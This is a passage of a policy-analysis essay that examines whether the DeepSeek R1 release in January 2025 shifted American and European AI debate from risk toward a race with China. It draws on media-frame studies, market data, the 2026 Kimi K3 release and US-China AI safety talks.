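Huynh and colleagues then tried to distinguish people who reacted directly to the news from those who picked up the subject through accounts they followed. They used a model from epidemiology in which interest spreads like an infection. To measure the direct reaction, they compared how quickly accounts that followed nobody currently posting about DeepSeek began posting about it on 27 January with the usual rate. The rate was 342 times higher than usual among economists, 110 times higher among political scientists and 19 times higher among AI researchers. The figure for AI researchers is probably lower because more of them were already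 talking about DeepSeek. Most of the economists and political scientists who posted had evidently ignored it until it became mainstream news.

Participation was still modest. About 21% of the accounts in the general AI group posted about DeepSeek, against 9.7% in computer science, 4% in political science and 0.4% in marine biology. Starter packs favour prominent accounts, so interest across Bluesky as a whole may have been lower. The count also doesn't show which frames the posts used, because the researchers searched only for the company's name.

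On other networks, some of the posts may not reflect public interest. Graphika, a company that analyses social media, found that Chinese state, state-linked and pro-China accounts had promoted stories celebrating R1 as a threat to American dominance. Anyone counting online mentions of an AI race would need to separate these posts from American ones.

The race frame lasted longer than interest in DeepSeek. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (April 2026) described the idea of a race with China as a favourite refrain of both parties, though legislators used it to defend very different policies. If DeepSeek triggered the shift, it must have changed something that lasted after interest in DeepSeek faded, such as the arguments politicians were used to making.

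### AI in the news as a whole

DeepSeek looks less important in counts of all AI news. Reitis-Munstermann, Kotseva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the European Commission and Parliament, counted 293,729 articles from mainstream outlets around the world between January 2022 and July 2025. Coverage was below 1,000 articles a month throughout 2022 and about twelve times higher by June 2023. It peaked in January 2024, a year before R1's release, and had fallen by nearly half by March 2025.

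The search terms may partly explain this decline. The researchers looked for phrases such as "generative AI" and "large language model" in the headline or roughly the first 300 characters of each article. Neither "DeepSeek" nor "ChatGPT" was on the list, so an article about DeepSeek's effect on Nvidia's share price could easily have been left out. Journalists may also have begun to write "AI" instead of "generative AI", which would lower the count even if coverage had not fallen.

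The search did catch some of the DeepSeek coverage. The researchers grouped similar articles and used a language model to label each group. Two of the five main topics they list for January 2025 are about DeepSeek, and a third is Stargate. Three of the seven topics for February involve DeepSeek, including the bans several countries placed on it. The first topic for March is China's emergence and its rivalry with OpenAI. China is not in the topics for April, May or June, but a topic on American and Chinese AI strategy appears in July, when the White House published the AI Action Plan.

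The list is selective, so a topic's absence is weak evidence that it got little coverage. Still, the list suggests DeepSeek was a leading story for about two months and competition with China for about three. China then returned to the list in a month when the US government had made news about the race.

The report also sorted articles into 14 general frames, such as economics, morality, and security and defence, but none is a race frame. An article about beating China might count as economic, political or security news. The published results combine all the months, so they can't show whether coverage changed in early 2025.

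*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint, covers a more relevant period, with 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. It finds that coverage rose in October 2024 and again in January 2025, then gradually declined in mid-2025. About 18.3% of the headlines were positive in tone and 5.1% negative, and those with a strong frame leaned towards opportunity over risk.

More headlines about opportunity would not in themselves show a turn to the race, because the two are different subjects. A headline about AI helping doctors is about opportunity but not China, while "China threatens America's AI lead" is a race headline with a gloomy tone. The preprint sorts headlines by time and by whether they emphasise benefits or dangers, so it would miss a change from one kind of worry to another. The rise in January 2025 is also hard to interpret, because Stargate, the new government's first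 orders and DeepSeek all made news that month.

### Counting the competition frame

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has measured a "competition frame" in news coverage, which is close to the race frame and describes AI as a contest between two or more actors. In its first study, CSET searched for this frame in more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* between 2012 and 2019. The number of articles using it grew, but their share of AI articles peaked in 2015. CSET also recorded whether each writer used the frame to explain the state of the world, call for change or criticise the idea of a race. Most were explaining, although calls for change and criticism were growing.

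*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to 325 American news sources and found 125,567 articles that mentioned AI between 2012 and 2020. It searched for words such as "Sputnik", "arms race" and "rivalry" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, and compared the competition frame with three others.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
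|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work (AI takes people's jobs) | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush (AI creates great wealth) | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots (weapons choose their own targets) | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The competition frame was therefore more common than the other three long before DeepSeek existed, which is more evidence that R1 did not introduce it. But only 2.6% of the articles used any of the four frames, and many of the rest were ordinary business news. None of the other three frames matches the risk frame, since they mostly leave out misuse by criminals and loss of control over AI systems.

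The competition frame is also broader than the race frame because it includes rivalry between companies. Google was the organisation these articles mentioned most often. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, accounted for 380 of the 1,702 uses, compared with 105 for *The New York Times*, so some of what the study counted was probably marketing.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covers AI news from the years just before R1. It used language models to write a one-sentence "moral" for each of 8,924 AI articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. The North American morals featured risk, scepticism and greed more often than those from elsewhere, and competitiveness less often. Cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points after adjusting for the more negative tone of North American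 articles, so some of the apparent worry about AI reflected the usual negativity of North American news. The paper came out in October 2026, but its articles end on 9 September 2024, more than four months before R1.

### The missing series

The dataset in *Framing Generative AI Governance in Online News* (Couaran, Pathania and Nair, 2026) comes closest to showing how news coverage framed AI governance before and after the DeepSeek shock. It covers 1,116,091 online articles from November 2022 to June 2026 that mention generative AI and contain some sign of being about governance, such as a policy term. The researchers used keyword lists in nine languages, checked the matches with a language model, and published a monthly score for each of six frames. Because one frame's keywords overlap with the words used to select articles, it is safer to compare scores between months than between frames.

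| Month | Economic competition and labour | Risk and safety | Regulation and governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| November 2024 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| December 2024 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| January 2025 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 1.52 |
| February 2025 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.13 |
| March 2025 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 1.25 |
| April 2025 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

The competition score rose slightly in February and was below its December level in March. If DeepSeek had permanently raised the level of race talk, the score should have jumped in late January and stayed up. The scores for regulation and risk rose most in January, perhaps because Trump had just revoked Biden's order and journalists were explaining what the order had done.

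The average monthly risk score fell from 0.67 in 2024 to 0.38 in 2025, while the average competition score fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Competition rose relative to risk only because the risk score fell faster. The risk score had already dropped in November 2024, the month of Trump's election, but it varies so much that a single month is weak evidence. It was back up to 0.87 in June 2025.

These figures are weak evidence against a large, lasting effect of DeepSeek on the news. The competition frame covers jobs and markets as well as rivalry between countries, so a fall in talk about unemployment could hide a rise in talk about China. The dataset also leaves out stories about the market crash that contain no policy terms. Its articles come from around the world, but the claimed shift to an AI race is about American debate. The dataset records the region of each source, so someone could repeat the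 count for American outlets with a narrower frame.

There is even less data on Congress. Leach's study of the Senate's AI hearings ends in 2024. *What Washington says about AGI* used language models to collect every member's public statements and score how much each member focuses on competition with China. A single score per member can't show whether anyone's focus changed in January 2025, and the paper warns that its method is subjective and noisy. R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), by a witness at three hearings, says the race with China had become the dominant AI concern in Congress. This firsthand account is useful, but it does not date the change to within a week.

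A better count could use the Congressional Record, which prints floor speeches from both chambers by date. Researchers could count speeches that use race language for each day of 2024 and 2025 with CSET's method, whose search terms already included "Sputnik". For example, in Congressional Record's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Chuck Schumer opened his remarks on 27 January with DeepSeek and said the news was "precisely why I made AI a top priority in the last Congress". The count would correctly record this as race language on the day of the shock, although Schumer was presenting the news as a reason for something he had already done.

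### Separating 20 January from 27 January

Researchers could run an interrupted time series analysis on daily counts, extending the earlier trend past the date of an event and comparing it with the counts that followed. A sudden change in level or slope at that date is evidence that the event had an effect, assuming that the old trend would otherwise have continued and that nothing else relevant happened at the same time.

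January 2025 breaks the second assumption if researchers treat it as a single event, so they would need to include both dates. The share of AI stories using the race frame on day *t* of the year could be written as:

*share = a + bt + cP + dQ + eQ × 2^(−(t − 27)/h)*

Here *a* is the starting level and *b* the existing trend. *P* changes from 0 to 1 on 20 January, and *Q* does so on 27 January. So *c* is the rise that began with the inauguration, *d* is the lasting rise after the shock, and *e* is a temporary rise that halves every *h* days. Under the trigger explanation, the starting level should be low and *d* should be large. Under the coincidence explanation, *d* should be near zero and the rise should appear in *b* or *c*. Under the amplifier explanation, there should be some rise before the shock and a further one after it, part of which fades.

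The shares in this table are invented to show how the method works. The days in each month are given equal weight.

| Invented daily share of AI stories using the race frame | Inauguration alone | DeepSeek alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–19 January | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 20–26 January | 15% | 10% | 13% |
| 27 January | 15% | 30% | 21% |
| 28 January | 15% | 25% | 19% |
| 29 January | 15% | 20% | 18% |
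| 30 January | 15% | 18% | 16% |
| 31 January | 15% | 17% | 15% |
| Every day in February | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| **Average for January** | **11.9%** | **11.9%** | **11.9%** |
| **Average for February** | **15%** | **15%** | **15%** |

The three invented histories have different causes but identical monthly averages. In the first, the share rises by five points with the new government, and DeepSeek has no effect. In the second, DeepSeek causes a spike that leaves a lasting rise of five points, with no effect from the inauguration. In the third, the inauguration adds three lasting points, while DeepSeek adds two lasting points and six more that disappear within days. Someone with only the monthly averages would see a rise from 11.9% to 15% and could attribute it to the inauguration, DeepSeek or both.

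Weekly averages help a little, because 20 and 27 January were both Mondays, with exactly one week between them. In the invented example, that week averages 15%, 10% or 13%, depending on the cause. In real data, though, one weekly average between two events isn't enough to tell a step from a trend that was already rising, or from an unusual week. Couaran and colleagues had a similar problem when they compared coverage before and after 11 milestones in AI governance. They shortened each comparison so that it did not run into the next milestone, and they treated the results of three comparisons as only indicative because the periods were so short. Under the same rule, a comparison around 27 January could use at most seven days on each side, since the inauguration came seven days earlier.

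Daily data would show, with some uncertainty, whether the share rose before the 27th, which is the main difference between the three histories. If the chosen newspapers published 100 AI stories a day and 10% used the race frame, chance alone would typically move the daily figure by about three points, as much as the inauguration's whole effect in the third history. Pooling the seven days from the 20th to the 26th would reduce the error to a little over one point, which is probably enough to detect a five-point rise but barely enough for a three-point one. The true error would be larger, because newspapers follow up each other's stories and publish less at weekends. If the race frame were as rare as CSET's competition frame was in 2020, at 1.3%, researchers would need many more articles.

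A rise on 20 January would also be hard to interpret, since R1 came out that day too. The Bluesky counts help here, because if most people outside AI ignored R1 during its first week, a rise in general newspapers that week more likely came from the new government and Stargate. This argument is weaker for technology publications, whose readers and writers may well have noticed R1 at once.

Counts for the days after 27 January have a different problem, because so many of the AI stories were about DeepSeek itself. The race frame's share could have risen simply because newspapers were covering a Chinese company, even if they described AI no differently in other stories. Researchers could check this by repeating the count without the articles that name DeepSeek. If the share still jumped on 27 January and stayed up, that would be good evidence that the shock had changed the wider debate. If the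 jump disappeared, the shock would look more like a big news story that passed.

Even then, daily data could show when a change began much better than why it lasted. Vance gave his Paris speech 15 days after the shock, and the government kept talking about winning as it announced policies. By March, a high share of race stories could be a lasting effect of DeepSeek or the result of reporters quoting the new administration.

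## Other model releases and other countries

DeepSeek released two impressive models in late 2024 without alarming American politicians. In July 2026 the release of a much stronger Chinese model, Kimi K3, coincided with a similar fall in share prices, but the Trump administration kept arranging talks with China about AI safety. A cheap and capable Chinese model is therefore probably not enough by itself to shift a government's focus from AI risk to an AI race. Europe is harder to compare because Britain, France and the EU had begun to put growth ahead of risk before R1 came out, and soon afterwards the American government wanted them to go further.

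### DeepSeek's models of late 2024

On 20 November 2024, two months before it released R1, DeepSeek put a reasoning model called R1-Lite-Preview on its website. OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first version of its own reasoning model, ten weeks earlier, and DeepSeek reported that R1-Lite-Preview matched or beat it on two hard sets of mathematics problems. Anyone could send the model up to 50 free messages a day, but DeepSeek published neither the weights nor a paper. The release got little attention outside the specialist press.

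V3 followed on 26 December, with its weights, a technical report and the $5.6 million estimate that newspapers repeated a month later. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that day that DeepSeek had trained it "on a joke of a budget". Nvidia's shares still reached a record closing price on 6 January, so investors either missed the news or didn't think it mattered. Congress was away and newsrooms were thinly staffed the day after Christmas, which may explain some of the muted response. But R1-Lite, released on an ordinary Wednesday, had also drawn little attention.

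Much had changed by the day of the DeepSeek shock:

| | R1-Lite, 20 November | V3, 26 December | R1, 20 January | The shock, 27 January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning close to OpenAI's best | On some maths tests | No | Yes | Yes |
| Weights free to download | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training cost of V3 public | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trump in office | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stargate announced | No | No | No | Yes |
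| DeepSeek's app top of the App Store | No | No | No | Yes |

The training cost is the weakest explanation for the alarm, because it had been public for a month. Capability is a better one, since R1 was the first Chinese model to come close to the full version of o1. But capability doesn't explain the delay, because R1 was as capable on Tuesday 21 January as on the following Monday. A defender of the information explanation could reply that outsiders needed a few days to run the model and check DeepSeek's scores. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at Italy's central bank, offers some support for this, noting that share prices moved only after early adoption figures and outside analyses had circulated.

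The app, which DeepSeek had launched only that month, probably mattered more than the analyses. OpenAI charged $20 a month for access to o1, so many people who downloaded the free DeepSeek app were using a reasoning model for the first time, and could watch it write out its reasoning. Senators and fund managers need help to interpret a score on a mathematics test, but they could see for themselves that a Chinese app was more popular than ChatGPT.

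Stargate sharpened the contrast. Nvidia's shares rose more than 4% the day after Trump announced the project, as investors bet on $500 billion of new data centres. Five days later, many of the same investors read that a Chinese company had matched OpenAI for a tiny fraction of that sum. The comparison was misleading, but part of Nvidia's fall that Monday only reversed the previous week's rise.

Stargate and the app's success came in the same week, so four dates can't separate their effects. The timing slightly favours the app, which climbed the charts over the weekend as the alarm grew, days after Stargate was announced. The change of government looks less important for starting the alarm, because Trump had already been in office for a week, with R1 freely available, when it began. It mattered more for how people used the alarm. Sacks cited R1 to defend revoking Biden's AI order, though Schumer,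 in opposition, was just as quick to use R1 for his own purposes.

### Two similar falls in share prices

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1, and ranked third on a widely used index of AI ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Taboga compared share prices around this release with those around R1's. Some of the results were:

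| Change in price | 24–27 January 2025 | 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 (large American companies) | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 (mostly technology) | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese AI developer) | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax (Chinese AI developer) | not yet listed | −17.1% |

The American market as a whole fell by the same amount, but different companies suffered. Taboga's explanation is that investors learned different things from R1 and K3. DeepSeek had reported very low costs, so investors wondered whether AI companies would need as many chips as Nvidia expected to sell them. Moonshot made no such claim, and it charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol but far more than DeepSeek had charged for R1. Investors learned that there was another good supplier at roughly the going rate, which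 was worst for small Chinese companies selling similar products.

Taboga treats these figures as descriptive, not as estimates of what the releases caused. To estimate a release's effect, economists usually subtract the amount each share would have moved anyway, often predicted from its past relationship with the whole market. Taboga reports the raw changes. Both periods fell in an earnings season, when companies publish their results, and the July 2026 period also included a wider reassessment of chip companies and a re-escalation of the war between the United States and Iran.

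The identical falls in the S&P 500 could also be partly a coincidence of the dates chosen. Taboga measured from the closing price on the first day to the closing price on the last, so the 2025 period covers one day of trading, Monday 27 January, while the 2026 period covers two. The figures are also not upper limits on the effect of each release, because good news can offset a loss. If the market fell by 1.5% on a day when strong company results alone would have raised it by 1%, the bad news would have lowered it by 2.5%.

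Even so, the comparison helps in judging DeepSeek's political effect. The trigger explanation is that a frightening fall in the markets led Americans to see AI as a contest with China. If so, two falls of similar overall size should have had broadly similar political effects, although a 17% fall in the share price of America's leading chip company makes a better headline than losses at two Chinese firms.

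The fear behind the 2025 fall in stocks also turned out to be wrong. Taboga notes that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, as cheaper AI led people to use more of it. American officials were still talking about a race long after investors had stopped worrying about DeepSeek.

### What Americans said about Kimi K3

Race talk came faster in 2026 than in 2025. The day after the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened by claiming that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". Bennett and Hudgins described "shockwaves through Washington and Silicon Valley" on American public television. Nobody has published a count, so we can't say how much race talk rose or how quickly it faded. Race talk also started from a much higher level in 2026, since the White House had published its AI Action Plan a year earlier.

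It is odd that people were shocked a second time, since Epoch AI and Amodei had both put DeepSeek less than a year behind in January 2025. According to Axios, American policymakers were still reassuring themselves in 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind, so the first shock had not led them to expect the gap to close. K3 didn't quite close it. A week after the release, the British and American government testing centres jointly reported that K3's hacking abilities were well below those of other leading models (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

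David Sacks was again among the first to draw a political lesson. By July 2026 he had left his post as Trump's AI "czar" but still co-chaired the president's council of science advisers. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quoted him saying that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve new models before release. "This is how you lose the AI race," he wrote. He had drawn nearly the same lesson from R1, and Axios pointed out that he had been recommending the same approach for years.

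But the debate Sacks was joining had changed since January 2025, when Trump had just removed the main federal safety rules and few people in power were asking for new ones. Five weeks before K3 came out, Anthropic proposed a law that would let the government block advanced models that failed independent safety tests, with fines based on a company's worldwide revenue. Americans were therefore already arguing about new safety rules when K3 came out, and opponents of those rules could cite it.

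Like DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K3 was a focusing event, a sudden event that draws attention to a policy issue, and people used it to support different causes. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed American immigration policy, while the AI critic Gary Marcus wanted Congress to investigate.

Officials mostly talked about theft. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's Fable through distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually a larger one. Distillation is a common and often legitimate way to make a small model. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, warned that sanctions "will be on the table". Both men accepted ordinary open models, which the administration still supported.

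In February 2026 Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with its models, as Taboga recounts. It is less clear how much such data collection contributed to K3. Braden Hancock, an AI researcher quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), said that the public had been able to use Fable only since 1 July, which left about two weeks to collect the data, train a model and release it. China's commerce ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, in a statement that Georgetown's CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

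Accusations of theft let officials credit China's success to the United States while still calling for action against China. Sacks had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in January 2025, but in 2026 far more senior officials took it up.

American companies disagreed about what to do. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said it was too early to tell whether the latest Chinese models were copied from OpenAI's. On 24 July Nvidia and a large group of other technology companies, including most American AI laboratories, signed an open letter defending open-weight models. Taboga agrees with the letter's warning that a general ban on Chinese models would cut Western companies off from cheap AI and protect American developers from competition.

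Trump's administration had threatened to block American access to Chinese models, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). But Trump was fairly relaxed in public. When reporters asked him on 27 July whether China was stealing American technology, he said "they're looking at us, and we're looking at them" and that America was "leading China substantially", according to IANS's *US ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026).

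### Proposals that officials had already dropped

K3 also revived an argument inside the government, unsettled after DeepSeek, over whether to restrict Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described four attempts to do so in 2025. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to deal with them. It also drafted rules treating Chinese open models as a supply-chain risk. Security officials considered a public warning about the laboratories, and the White House considered an order that would have made American companies liable for breaches if they ran Chinese models.

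Colleagues who wanted as little regulation as possible blocked all four. By July 2026 some of them had left, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, and officials who worried more about national security had gained influence. K3 came out during this change.

This account relies on anonymous sources, some of whom may have wanted to stop a ban by publicising it. If it is right, it is some of the best evidence on how much a Chinese model can affect American policy. The government's response depended heavily on who was in office. Officials who wanted to restrict Chinese AI had good reason to cite DeepSeek in 2025, when it was the best-known example, but they still lost. The same proposals had better prospects in 2026, after a second surprise, a change of staff and new fears about hacking.

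### Safety talks under the same president

Two months before K3, American officials had begun to discuss AI safety with China. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two delegations worked on a protocol to stop criminals and other groups from misusing the most powerful models, according to Lawder of Reuters. Bessent told CNBC that it was "of utmost importance" for America to stay ahead of China. He also said the talks were possible only because America was ahead, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported.

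Bessent argued that leading the race gave America the chance to negotiate, whereas people who use the race frame normally say that safety must wait until America has won. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington wanted the September talks because it was afraid of falling behind. So officials and commentators in both countries were explaining cooperation on AI in terms of who was winning.

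Chris Lehane of OpenAI signed the company's combative submission to the White House in March 2025, but in May 2026 he proposed a global system for governing AI and said that China might take part. It isn't clear that he had changed his mind about the rivalry, since he spoke in the week of Trump's summit, when it was easy to suggest talking to China. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, was more cautious, writing that the government had a "dual mandate" to beat China in the AI race and to manage the security problems along the way.

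The capabilities of new American models explain more of this change than China's actions do. Anthropic's Mythos had found serious weaknesses in widely used software, and a bipartisan group of 32 House members had written to the national cyber director asking for urgent action. A Republican government could now discuss safety while still wanting to win the AI race.

K3 did not stop the talks. The news that officials planned to meet in September came out on 21 July, five days after the release and in the same week that Bessent threatened Chinese companies with sanctions. He was also expected to lead the American side. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. (Biden's officials had held one in Geneva in May 2024.)

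Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, then agreed in September to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that Trump had called beating China the main thing that mattered in the AI race, and that nobody had explained what counted as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House statement, which called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese statement, which called it "AI". The agreement was modest, but it would have seemed very unlikely in the weeks after Vance's speech in Paris.

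Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. In the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar welcomed the rule as protection for "America's lead in the AI race".

Four days later he and the chairman of the House homeland security committee published *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), a long report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had opened their investigation in April, so K3 can't have prompted it but must have made the findings easier to promote. Their main comparison was with Huawei's telephone equipment and DJI's drones, not Sputnik. Americans bought those products because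 they were cheap and good, and the government later struggled to remove them. The committee said Chinese AI was following the same path (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

The chairs had reason to think that adoption was spreading. Taboga found that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the share of use going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026. Total use of those models still rose nearly fortyfold because the market grew so quickly.

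Much of the report is about danger. It describes a Chinese model that matched an American one at writing complete hacking programs. Five months earlier, Anthropic had thought the American model too dangerous for general release. Anyone could remove the Chinese model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The chairs also pointed to attacks on South Korean banks, in which the hacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. They combined the race and risk frames by treating China as both the rival and the source of the harm.

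American officials still described AI as a contest with China, and they were doing more to restrict Chinese companies than in early 2025. But the risk frame had regained much of its influence, and the government no longer treated safety mainly as a handicap. The risk frame's recovery counts against the view that DeepSeek changed American politics permanently. It also counts against the coincidence explanation, which predicts that the race frame will stay dominant for as long as the same people hold power. Trump was still president, though several of his advisers had left and the technology had become more worrying.

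### Britain, France and the EU

Europeans used R1 and read about Nvidia's losses in the same week as Americans, but they had not just elected Donald Trump. If DeepSeek alone caused the shift from AI risk to a race, Europe should have made a similar shift after 27 January and not before, but the dates do not fit that prediction well.

| Date | Decision | Distance from the DeepSeek shock |
|---|---|---|
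| 2024 | France names its planned summit the AI "Action" Summit | months before |
| 13 January 2025 | Britain publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan | 14 days before |
| 29 January | The European Commission publishes a plan to make the EU more competitive, with new AI computing centres | 2 days after |
| 2 February | The first bans in the EU's AI Act take effect | 6 days after |
| 9 February | President Emmanuel Macron announces €109 billion of AI investment in France | 13 days after |
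| 11 February | The Commission announces a €200 billion AI investment plan and withdraws a proposed law on liability for AI; Britain declines to sign the Paris statement | 15 days after |
| 14 February | Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute | 18 days after |

Britain is the clearest case of a shift that began before R1. In July 2024, Keir Starmer's Labour government asked the investor Matt Clifford to write the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which moved Britain's attention to growth. The year before, Clifford had helped organise the Bletchley Park safety summit, the risk frame's greatest diplomatic success. His plan made 50 recommendations, including a twentyfold increase in publicly owned computing power by 2030. When Starmer launched it, a week before R1 came out, he said Britain must "win the global race".

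Starmer used the image of a race to argue for moving quickly. Unlike in the American version, he did not present it mainly as a contest with China, and the plan kept the institute that tested advanced models for safety. Neither DeepSeek nor Trump's return to office had any obvious part in his use of the image. Britain's economy was growing slowly, and the new government wanted something hopeful to say about it.

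The French government made a similar choice when it named its AI summit. Britain had held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, and its successor in Seoul kept safety near the top of the agenda. In 2024, France named the next one the "AI Action Summit" and made safety one part of a programme that included jobs, culture and innovation. When Macron announced the investments on the eve of the summit, he called them France's equivalent of Stargate. Most of the money was private, as it was in Stargate. He may also have been thinking about DeepSeek, but he measured France against an American project.

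In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind in new technology, partly because of its own rules. The Commission's plan of 29 January 2025 followed from that report. It came out two days after the DeepSeek shock, too soon for DeepSeek to have shaped it.

DeepSeek's influence on the investment plan of 11 February is harder to judge, because two weeks was enough time to change a speech and perhaps to raise a target. On the same day the Commission dropped a proposed law to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. But the AI Act, a much more important law, went ahead on schedule. The EU weakened and delayed parts of it only later, and Axios reported in May 2026 that the European Parliament had agreed to the changes.

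Some governments responded directly to DeepSeek but mostly treated it as a danger. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app within days over its handling of personal information. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in early February, and the Czech government took a similar step that July, as Taboga notes. These decisions were about privacy and espionage, and officials could have made them without believing they were in an AI race.

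### American pressure on Europe

Europe is an imperfect comparison because Trump's election affected it too. On 23 January Trump told the World Economic Forum in Davos that the EU treated American companies unfairly, and he described its fines on technology companies as a form of taxation. Vance then attacked European regulation in Paris, in front of the people responsible for it. A European government that relaxed its AI policy in February 2025 might have been responding to DeepSeek, Trump's tariffs or both.

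The details of the British decisions suggest that Washington influenced them more than DeepSeek did. On 11 February Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's statement, which China signed. Britain said that the text did not deal clearly enough with global governance or national security. Three days later, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Republicans had complained about both subjects since Trump's campaign, and neither had anything to do with DeepSeek. Britain was also hoping for a trade deal with the United States.

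Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. In late February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with Trump's administration. The delay is stronger evidence of American influence than the AI Safety Institute's change of name to the AI Security Institute. The delay kept new duties off companies, whereas the new name described much of what the institute already did, since it had worked on cyberattacks and biological weapons from the start.

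The evidence for American pressure is weaker for France and the EU. The French government had settled the summit's theme well before the American election, and Draghi's report came out two months before it. The Europeans who wanted faster growth and lighter rules did not need Trump to persuade them, although his tariffs may have helped them win arguments at home.

DeepSeek was just as famous in Brussels as in Washington, but it did not lead European governments to adopt the American idea that the main purpose of AI policy was to beat China. In her speech at the Paris summit, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, rejected the idea that Europe was too late because the United States and China had already got ahead. "The AI race is far from being over," she said, describing a race in which America was as much a competitor as China.

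## Early 2025 without DeepSeek

Without DeepSeek, Donald Trump would almost certainly still have revoked Joe Biden's AI order, signed his own and sent J. D. Vance to Paris to attack AI regulation. Fewer people would have talked about Sputnik, advocates of tighter chip controls would have had a weaker case, and OpenAI would probably have taken longer to return to open-weight models. Nobody can observe a 2025 without DeepSeek, but political scientists have studied how sudden events change policy, and historians have long argued about the effects of Sputnik, which Americans cited as a precedent in January 2025.

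### What a sudden event can do

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea of a focusing event in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, for which he interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. He described policymaking as three separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have ready, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. Policy can change when someone connects all three during a short "window of opportunity". A focusing event can open the window by giving a problem "a little push". The event might be a disaster, a symbol that catches on or something that happens to a policymaker personally.

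Kingdon thought these events needed "accompaniments", such as ideas already in circulation or a similar event shortly before. He was especially cautious about symbols, such as the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine. He thought such symbols reinforced a concern people already had and did not create it.

Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, defines a potential focusing event more narrowly, as one that is rare, does harm or suggests future harm, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. R1's release on 20 January does not fit this definition, because specialists knew about it a week before most officials did. The DeepSeek shock of 27 January comes much closer, because almost everyone learned of the fall in share prices at once. Birkland calls such events "potential" because researchers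 can tell how much attention they drew only by looking at what followed, which he does over two years.

Birkland also criticises his own earlier work. He used to assume that an event made a problem clearer because people would investigate its causes and learn from them. He now thinks that large events become symbols, which each group interprets to suit its aims. He concludes that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but do not create new policies by themselves.

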